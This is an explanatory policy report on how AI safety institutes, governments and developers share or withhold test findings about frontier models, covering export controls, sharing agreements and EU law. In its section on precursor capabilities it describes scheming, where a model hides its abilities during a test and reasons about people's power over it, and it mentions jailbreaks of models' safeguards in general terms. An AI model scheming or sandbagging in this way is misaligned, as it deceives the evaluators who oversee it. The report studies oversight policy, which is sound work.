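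Britain's agreement with Australia dates from 25 May 2026. The two institutes will share information on frontier capabilities, collaborate on good testing practice and exchange research findings, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from the British technology department (DSIT). The agreement also allows staff exchanges. The Australian minister Tim Ayres said it would help the institutes to "identify risks early", according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach early through the agreement only if UK AISI had known about the breach, and nothing public suggests that UK AISI did.

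The agreement with Canada is the most specific about secrecy. The UK and Canada first announced a partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. Under the new terms, set out in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also work together on security standards and set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods, but they promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

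The promise to "establish" regular exchanges suggests that the British and Canadian institutes had so far shared findings only occasionally, even though the countries are close allies and the institutes had been partners for more than two years. If they already had a routine way of telling each other what new models could do, they would have had little reason to announce one. The wording may just be diplomatic habit, though.

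Other pairs of institutes have worked together without Britain. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a joint test with South Korea of whether agents could do ordinary office and customer-service work without leaking data. Across 12 tasks, the two institutes found that an agent could finish the job correctly and still mishandle private information. The result is useful to testers anywhere because checking only whether the job was done would have missed the problem.

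### The developers' own channel

AI companies have their own agreement. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share three categories of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in models, such as ways round their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own.

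A competitor could therefore learn of a dangerous capability through the Forum before any foreign government does. Companies have good reason to warn each other because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another's. The Forum's founding mandate was to connect industry with civil society and government, but the 2025 agreement is between the member firms. The Forum says it wants to refine the arrangement over time to support work with the wider AI field, but it has set no date and has not committed to informing any particular government.

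### Findings about unreleased models

Institutes share their methods freely. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is public, as is Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, and the joint exercise on agents used both. An institute that develops a good method benefits when others adopt it, because their results become easier to check and compare. Sharing a method also rarely requires a developer's consent.

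By contrast, perhaps only a few governments have findings about unreleased models. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received Mythos for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. In late April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work. She named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Her remarks don't establish whether any of them had received the findings before publication.

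In a blog post on disclosure, the Canadian institute suggests sharing more by giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. Evaluators who find a way round a model's safeguards could send the method securely to the developer or to members of the Network, and leave it out of public reports. The same approach would suit transcripts of successful attacks. However, the Network has not announced a secure system for sending such material or rules for what recipients may do with it.

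Institutes may well share more than they publish, since a successful confidential exchange leaves no public trace. The British account of December's encryption discovery became public only because an official mentioned it to journalists, and that information had passed between intelligence agencies. No agreement made public so far obliges safety institutes to pass on their pre-release findings, but the public record can't show that they keep those findings to themselves.

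### Britain's offer

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, does not set out the terms or which countries would qualify. The offer could mean training, help with running tests, British evaluations on request or early access to results.

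Burnham can offer the institute's staff, software and methods on his own authority. He has less control over findings that depend on a developer's cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI's access to unreleased models has been under threat. If Britain passed findings to other governments without the developer's agreement, it might receive fewer models to test. Britain could safely start by sharing findings on open-weight models, which anyone can already download and which other governments most urgently need to know about.

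Britain also wants to put AI safety at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, during which it hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact". UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami. The G20 would bring in China and India, which are not in the Network, and give Germany and Italy their own seats, but Singapore and Kenya are not G20 members.

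The proposed compact has four principles. Three are that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The other is that developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and that governments and the public should be told about the risks. This principle is the closest of the four to a duty to warn, but Britain has not yet said whether it would oblige a developer to tell every government at risk or only its own.

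## Why do governments and developers withhold models and findings?

Britain can share findings only about models its institute gets to test, and most of those models are American. In 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to them at least twice. In June it used a legal order, which lasted 18 days. In September it reportedly made a private request, and much of the public information about that request comes from anonymous officials.

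### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went mostly to vetted organisations. UK AISI had tested both before release, as a British minister told the House of Lords a week later (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted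 to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Telling users apart by nationality would have been hard, partly because customers build models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that a company's internal tools and agents may send requests to a model without anyone logging in.

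Anthropic announced the order, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The reason for the order is less certain. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) relays reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks, and that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. Neither report has a named source. If the report about the China-linked group is right, the government had a better reason than the one Anthropic described.

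The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. An unnamed source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put the number at more than 100. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

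Foreign governments lost more than 18 days of access in the episode. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for Mythos, got an offer in early June and lost it within days. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at the Network's July meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action. Yoo had spoken to Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute. The US government had acted on a finding about a product in use around the world, and the delegates' request to hear about such findings before losing access was modest.

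### When showing a colleague counts as an export

US law counts giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a "deemed export" because the law treats the technology as if it had gone to that person's home country. A Californian company that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its office may need the same licence as it would to send the design to India. Permanent US residents ordinarily don't count as foreign under this rule. A related rule covers re-exports, so a British laboratory that holds the design under licence may need further permission before it shows the design to a French employee.

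Until June, the United States had aimed its AI export controls mainly at chips and other hardware, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It is debatable whether typing questions into a model that stays on an American server transfers any technology, but the directive avoided that question by banning access itself.

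A rule based on nationality is awkward for a safety institute. The June directive, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments. Xander Davies, an American whom The Indian Express profiled in May, leads UK AISI's red team, the group that attacks models' safeguards. Read literally, the directive would have let Davies use the models in London but barred his British colleagues. It would also have barred a British scientist on loan to the US institute, which would have made the staff exchanges in several bilateral agreements hard to carry out.

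A licence could solve part of this, but an institute might still have to record its employees' nationalities and keep some of them away from a model or its logs. A single approval covering the institute and everyone who works there might be simpler. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the licence requirement for approved companies and their non-American staff in the June approvals, and his department could do the same for a foreign safety institute.

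Export rules can apply to findings too. A score reveals little, but the government could choose to treat a detailed account of how a safeguard works as controlled technology. The rules generally don't cover information that is already public. A US developer might therefore be free to publish a finding but need a licence to share it confidentially with one foreign scientist.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

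On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

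UK AISI officially confirmed the exclusion in a letter it published. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. The motive is not on the record. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for the exclusion, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, describes this as unconfirmed. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

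On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

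The American official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. Both statements can be true if US officials had tested Astra first.

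Such a request has no legal force, but Anthropic had reasons to comply. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the June directive had shown that the government could issue an order instead. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published after the directive by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse. It also noted that being a trusted partner of the US government can be commercially valuable.

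The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed the request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on the record that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, though The Indian Express noted that he did not name all of them.

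Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Narayan's statement doesn't establish that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI, at least, was again letting Britain test models before their release. Narayan was cautious about how long any arrangement would last when a country relies on "someone else's technology".

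In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, and it listed the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in British policy. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would help when a developer is reluctant, but much less when the developer's home government blocks access, because a US company under a US export order would stay out of the British market rather than break the order.

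### CAISSI stops publishing

Other countries would have less to fear from a US-first rule if the American institute, CAISSI, published what it found. But on 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. In August, only weeks after the institute's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, Congress had begun asking why its test reports had stopped. CAISSI also had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

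The article's most serious claim, that CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, has weaker support. It comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

Some people think a closer link to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Critics fear that political officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. The article describes no case in which this has happened.

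Even so, if CAISI now tests a model and publishes nothing, partners can't tell whether it found nothing alarming, ran short of staff or was told to keep quiet. Britain can compare a private American finding with its own tests if it has the model, but a country without a large institute has to take the finding on trust. Any partner could reasonably ask for the logs and test settings along with CAISI's conclusion, and ask who cleared it.

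Foreign governments also know little about which models the US government reviews. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but the capability threshold is classified, according to RUSI. The administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, which groups on the left and right have asked it to release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified US assessments. Under a US-first rule with no publication, many of them would have little else to rely on until a model was on sale.

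### Should the home state come first?

The unnamed American official defended the September request by saying that the United States should secure its own systems before sharing a model with partners. This is a respectable reason, because a government answers first to its own citizens, and a head start of a few weeks lets it secure hospitals and power grids before more people learn what a model can do. Some British politicians were sympathetic to the earlier restrictions. In the Lords debate, one peer said the US government had acted urgently on a security flaw, using the law available to it, with no hidden agenda.

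But hospitals and power grids in other countries run much of the same software as American ones, and attackers can reach American companies through their suppliers and offices abroad. UK AISI's early look at Mythos allowed the British government to advise companies and regulators on what to fix. When the June directive cut off foreign defenders, a group of security leaders called for its removal because it put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

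The US could also test a model first and still leave Britain time to finish its own tests before launch. If US testers keep the model for the full 30 days in the executive order, Britain gets it on launch day. If they finish in three weeks, Britain has nine days, and UK AISI spent only four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

The risk of leaks is another reason to limit how many organisations have access. Suppose that each organisation with access has a 2% chance of an intrusion in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one intrusion that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one organisation and about 18% for ten. Agents that UK AISI was testing have also attacked real targets on the internet. In October, AISI described the security changes it had made to its test environment and said that work remained.

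But the US government had already approved more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5. On the same assumption, the risk with 100 organisations is 86.7%, and adding a foreign safety institute would raise it to 87.0%. The 2% figure is invented, and an institute may hold a more dangerous version of a model than a company does. Still, a government that trusts 100 organisations with a model needs a specific reason to distrust an allied institute.

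Developers have commercial secrets to protect, and an institute that tests an unreleased model learns some of them. Anthropic was also preparing to go public in 2026, at a valuation that could approach $1 trillion, so a leaked flaw could have been very expensive. RUSI adds that developers hesitate to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. Its test findings could become evidence in a case against them.

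Contracts can protect a developer's secrets while giving the institute access. Complete secrecy would also leave nobody independent to settle disputes like the one in June. The government considered the jailbreak serious enough to justify withdrawing a product, whereas Anthropic called it narrow and said testers had found no universal way round the safeguards. UK AISI was one of those testers. A peer claimed in the Lords that the institute had found ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and the minister neither confirmed nor denied it. A published assessment from the institute could have helped the public judge whether the withdrawal was justified.

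The remaining reason is bargaining power, since a government that gives away access to the best models may get nothing in return. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by The Next Web, argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software sooner if it changed how it regulates online speech.

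Britain does give something in return, though. UK AISI's red team got through the safeguards of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and it reports such problems to the companies so they can fix them, which also benefits American users. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so excluding it means doing without the larger team. America's bargaining power may not last either. RUSI expects countries that lose access to invest in their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, including Chinese models. Those countries would then have less reason to make concessions for access to American models.

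## Which findings should be shared, and with whom?

The reasons for withholding findings apply to some kinds of information much more than others. A leaked launch date may hurt a company for a few weeks, while a leaked method for getting models to show a dangerous capability could help attackers for as long as it works. Giving away an institute's testing software harms almost nobody. Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 suggest which kinds of information to share, and they differ most on what other governments should be told before a model's release.

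### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, considers what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. She chose those two because their countries have frontier developers, which gives them more direct access to information.

Her test has two questions. Could the information include a company's sensitive material? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security? If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, although it may tell a trusted ally privately. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

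| Tier | What falls in it |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from setting up an institute, standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research, risk estimates and capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, test results once the model is on release |
| Share only under high trust | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

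The default tier contains things that benefit the sender when others adopt them. If institutes agree on how to test, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Other institutes can also contribute research sooner if they don't have to build everything themselves. Thurnherr sees a danger in too much agreement, though. If every institute used Britain's tests, they would all miss whatever those tests miss.

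The middle tier is harder because the same document can help both defenders and attackers. A forecast that next year's models will be good at a particular crime helps police prepare, but criminals may also use it to decide which model to steal. The strictest tier protects the institutes' relationship with developers as well as national security. A detailed report of a break-in at an AI company could help others break in the same way.

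A test result changes tier on the day the model is released. UK AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been high-trust information for the few days between the end of testing and OpenAI's launch. After the launch, the institute could have decided case by case whether to share them with the Network before publishing them.

Oddly, the scheme puts the bare fact that an unreleased model can do something dangerous in a stricter tier than a detailed method for making models do it. Sharing the fact may annoy a developer, but sharing the method could help an attacker far more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) singles out methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and says that later work should split them up.

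Her test also takes no account of the size of the benefit. It assumes that sharing the information would be useful, but a single yes outweighs any benefit, whether the recipient would save an afternoon's work or prevent an epidemic.

### Early signs of a dangerous capability

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, want developers to tell governments about capabilities much sooner. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers promised that if they could not publish details, they would share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They didn't specify what they would share or when. Companies often disclosed capabilities only at release or later. OpenAI, for example, published the safety report for GPT-4o 86 days after releasing the model.

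The proposal relies on "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a more dangerous one requires. To empty a vault, for example, a burglar has to know about locks, which takes skill with tools, which takes hands that can hold them. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident.

Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. An early sign is that the model can reason about other people's power to affect it. A sign much closer to the red line is that it can hide its abilities during a test.

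A developer would tell its national institute as soon as it detected a precursor, before release. The institute would then alert foreign institutes that could keep the information secure. Findings about skills closer to the red line would need tighter security, so fewer people would see them.

This would give other countries more time than Thurnherr's scheme, but someone must first work out which precursor skills lead to each red line. The scheming example is offered only as an illustration. Many early precursors are also ordinary skills that almost every new model will have, so if an institute sent an alert for each one, people would soon stop reading them. And if an expert user can supply the precursor skills that a model lacks, the model may be dangerous well before it reaches the red line on its own.

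### Before training starts

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts earlier still. Training a frontier model takes months of planning, so a company knows a good deal about the model before it exists. Belfield lists eight things that it could disclose:

- when training should begin and end
- how much computing it will take
- what is in the training data, such as biological sequences
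- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor the model during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- what protects the site, the staff and the software
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

He would publish much of this unless doing so increased risk or gave away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. For example, full security details would go only to trusted bodies such as the home government, and the public would learn just enough to know whether the company was meeting its commitments.

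Several items on the list can also be checked against each other. Training time, computing power and the amount of data together give a rough idea of how capable a model should be. If a company plans a very large training run but predicts a model with modest capabilities, its government has reason to ask why.

The weak point for other countries is that the Seoul commitments don't oblige "home governments" to pass on the news that a company plans to start training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects safety institutes to want to share this news with each other, and says they will need secure systems to do so. Companies' own commitments to share information are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for sharing information with peers and governments, and asked for more detail on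 what the company would share and when.

### One finding under three proposals

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in June 2027. In April, its tests show that the model reliably helps with one part of a dangerous biological project but fails at the rest. The proposals would have different results for other countries.

| Proposal | What other countries learn before June | What they learn after release |
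|---|---|---|
| Belfield | What the developer made public before training, perhaps that the data included biological sequences | Nothing more, because the proposal covers only the period before and during training |
| Pistillo and Stix | The April finding, if their institute can keep it secure | Nothing specified |
| Thurnherr | Nothing through the Network, though a close ally might hear privately | The finding, if CAISSI decides to share it |

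Thurnherr asks what to share with all ten members of the Network, while Pistillo and Stix would exclude any institute with poor security. They disagree less over April than it seems, since both proposals would let CAISSI tell Britain or Canada. They differ more over a country like Kenya, which might have adequate security for this one alert but isn't a close American ally.

They also differ on how developers will react. Thurnherr worries that a company will stop cooperating if its unreleased results are shared abroad. Pistillo and Stix expect companies to accept sharing because institutes are neutral, don't compete with them and mostly have no power to punish them. Thurnherr's caution has some support from 2026, when Britain lost early access to a model even without a known leak.

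A recipient would also need to know why the model failed at the rest of the project. It may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be following an instruction to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that evaluators can sometimes tell the difference if the company explains how it has configured the model. But the fullest disclosures could expose methods that competitors copy or attackers exploit. In the April case, one sentence on whether safeguards were on during the test would remove much of the ambiguity at very little risk.

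### A rule for deciding

Weighing benefits against risks may give a different answer from sorting by category. As an illustration, an institute could share a finding when

expected harm averted by the recipient > expected harm from a leak + expected cost of lost developer cooperation

Each term is a probability multiplied by an amount. The leak term includes only the extra risk that sharing creates, because the information could leak from the sender anyway. All the numbers below are invented.

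| | Headline finding | Elicitation method |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted by the recipient | 20% × £100m = £20m | 30% × £100m = £30m |
| Harm from a leak | 10% × £20m = £2m | 10% × £500m = £50m |
| Lost cooperation | 5% × £200m = £10m | 5% × £200m = £10m |
| Decision | £20m > £12m, so share | £30m < £60m, so withhold |

The method is more useful to the recipient, who could test other models with it, but leaking it would do 25 times as much damage.

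Whether to share the headline depends mainly on the developer. If the chance of losing its cooperation rises from 5% to more than 9%, the institute should withhold the headline. If the developer agrees to the disclosure, that risk disappears and the case for sharing becomes very strong. Legal powers to require access have a similar effect, because the developer can't punish the institute by withdrawing. Thurnherr expects cooperation to matter less if institutes gain such powers.

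The developer's consent alone wouldn't change the decision on the method, because the expected harm from a leak alone is £50m. Sharing would become worthwhile if better security cut the chance of a leak below 4%. The sender might achieve that by inviting a foreign scientist to run the method on the sender's machines, so that no copy leaves the building.

The institute could also share part of the method, such as the tools and the computing budget, but leave out the prompts. If that averted £18m of expected harm and a leak would cost £50m, the institute should share, because the expected costs would total £15m (£5m for leaks and £10m for lost cooperation). Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured something similar for models of AI risk. They would share general insights widely and keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

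Perhaps the most contentious assumption is in the first row, which implicitly counts harm abroad the same as equal harm at home. A home state that gives foreign harm less than 60% of the weight it gives domestic harm would withhold even the headline. An official who wants American systems secured first and a Dutch official who wants a warning may agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do.

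### Can a headline start a race?

True information can be dangerous even when nobody misuses a model to get it. Researchers call such information an information hazard. Most people accept that a recipe for a weapon is one, but a critic could say that a result reported without technical detail is too, because a government that learns a rival's model has passed some threshold may press its own developers to catch up and skip safety tests. Thurnherr adds that leaked results can point competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising.

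Pistillo and Stix reply that a confidential exchange between neutral institutes is much less likely to set off a race than publication is. This is reasonable when the recipient keeps the finding secret, but a recipient government may have its own developers to encourage. A private message also adds little pressure to race when the developer has already announced the capability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating.

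The objection is strongest when a capability is new and unannounced, as with the biological finding in April. In the worked example, the institute should withhold the headline only if the race would raise a leak's damage from £20m to more than £100m. Some people will find that plausible for a biological weapon but not for a hacking score. The sender can reduce the risk by leaving out the developer's name and describing only what other countries should prepare for.

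An institute that withholds a finding as an information hazard should have to explain why, because the same reason could be used to hide an embarrassing result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests a procedure for researchers that governments could adapt. A committee records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction would help, how much it will disclose, and when it will review the decision. A public log shows that the restriction exists, and others can challenge the restriction.

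The review date matters most for cyber findings, because a transcript of a successful attack may become nearly harmless within six months, once most system owners have installed a patch. Without a date, nobody has much reason to review the finding again.

### Countries outside the top tier

Tiered access also has a political problem, since the countries with the least access may face just as much risk. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, acknowledge that no country is immune to autonomous cyberattacks or to chemical and biological threats. Yet they propose dividing the Network into core members, associates and observers, and giving only core members full access to shared resources. They would probably limit methods for testing national-security risks to institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Only four of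 the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, although others have other intelligence ties.

Their reasoning is practical. More members would bring money, staff and legitimacy, but some would also bring weaker cybersecurity.

The best reply to the charge of exclusion is that a country in a low tier for methods can still receive warnings. If an institute shared a headline with all nine other members of the Network, and each had an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Compared with telling one member, the expected harm from a leak would rise from £2m to about £12m, since the damage can occur only once. The harm averted would rise from £20m to £180m, because each country could protect itself. Sharing would still be worthwhile even if the developer was more likely than not to stop cooperating.

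This assumes that all nine would use the warning equally well, which is too generous. Even on that assumption, the elicitation method fails the test, because sharing it would avert £270m of harm but cost £316m.

A warning is of limited use to a government that can't act on it. In the Mythos case, the Dutch cyber agency knew the main finding but lacked the technical details it needed. The sender could tell a country in that position what to fix first without explaining how the attack worked. Poorer countries may also need training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their governments fund such support through AI capacity-building programmes abroad.

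### What the law allows

An institute may decide it should share a finding but have no right to do so. The first limit is usually the agreement that gave it access to the model. A good agreement would settle in advance which foreign institutes could receive a headline finding and what they could do with it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests terms for public reports that would also suit confidential ones. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluators would keep control of the text.

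Developers already accept limits of this kind among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats or improving safeguards. An institute could promise a developer that its foreign partners will observe the same limits. The Forum also warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

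Trade-secret law applies even to information that no contract covers. In Europe and the United States it broadly protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a score from a government's own tests does, and the case for protecting it weakens after release, when any customer can measure the model. American officials have to be especially careful, because a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime.

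Freedom-of-information law creates the opposite risk, that an institute will have to publish something it wanted to keep confidential. As Pistillo and Stix note, the American law exempts information classified to protect national security, and section 24 of the British law allows an exemption to safeguard national security. Both laws also have exemptions for commercial secrets. A finding sent abroad also becomes subject to the recipient's law, so the sender should check what a journalist there could obtain.

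The EU has the most explicit rules on passing findings to foreign governments. Article 78 of its AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of the rule, also mentions national security and classified information. But paragraph 5 of the article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and respect international and trade agreements, and the countries must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

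Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. The distinction matters because fear of competitors is a good reason for a company not to publish, but a much weaker reason not to tell an official bound to secrecy. Paragraph 5 does provide a confidential route, at least for foreign authorities.

That route is optional, but the Act sometimes requires sharing within the EU. Article 82 of the text adopted in 2024 and published by the Council of the EU covers high-risk AI systems that follow the rules but still endanger people. A national authority that finds one must immediately give the Commission and the other member states all the details it has. The article doesn't cover a general-purpose model merely because it is powerful, and it doesn't entitle countries outside the EU to be informed.

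Paragraph 5 of Article 78 may also prevent the EU from sharing confidential findings with UK AISI and CAISI, because they are not regulators. Pistillo and Stix, however, regard this lack of regulatory powers as an advantage, since a developer can speak more freely to a body that can't fine it. For the EU AI Office, which can impose fines, they suggest separating the staff who receive safety findings from those who enforce the law, or offering companies some protection from penalties.

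The Commission might read "regulatory authorities" broadly enough to include an institute, or send the finding through a British or American body that does regulate. It could perhaps also issue a warning that leaves out the confidential details. Paragraph 4 preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders, but doesn't mention countries outside the EU.

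## How do states exchange classified information?

Governments have exchanged military and intelligence secrets for decades on the condition that the recipient protects them adequately, much like the condition in the EU's AI Act. They usually sign a security agreement, which may be a treaty or something less formal, promising to protect each other's classified information to an agreed standard. The agreement normally governs what happens to information after a state has chosen to share it, and does not require states to share anything.

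### One report, three governments

Suppose an American intelligence agency learns from an intercepted message that hackers plan to break into the software that controls cranes at container ports, perhaps as early as 8 March 2027. The agency wants to tell Britain. British analysts then notice that EU ports use the same software, and they want to tell the European Commission.

The agency first classifies the report according to how much a leak would harm national security, in this case as Secret. It decides separately who may receive it. *ICD 710*, the US directive on markings from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, makes the originator responsible for both decisions and requires the lowest classification and the widest distribution that are safe. Two Secret reports can therefore have very different readerships. One may carry a marking that already permits release to Britain,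 while another may be marked ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means each new request must go back to the agency that wrote it.

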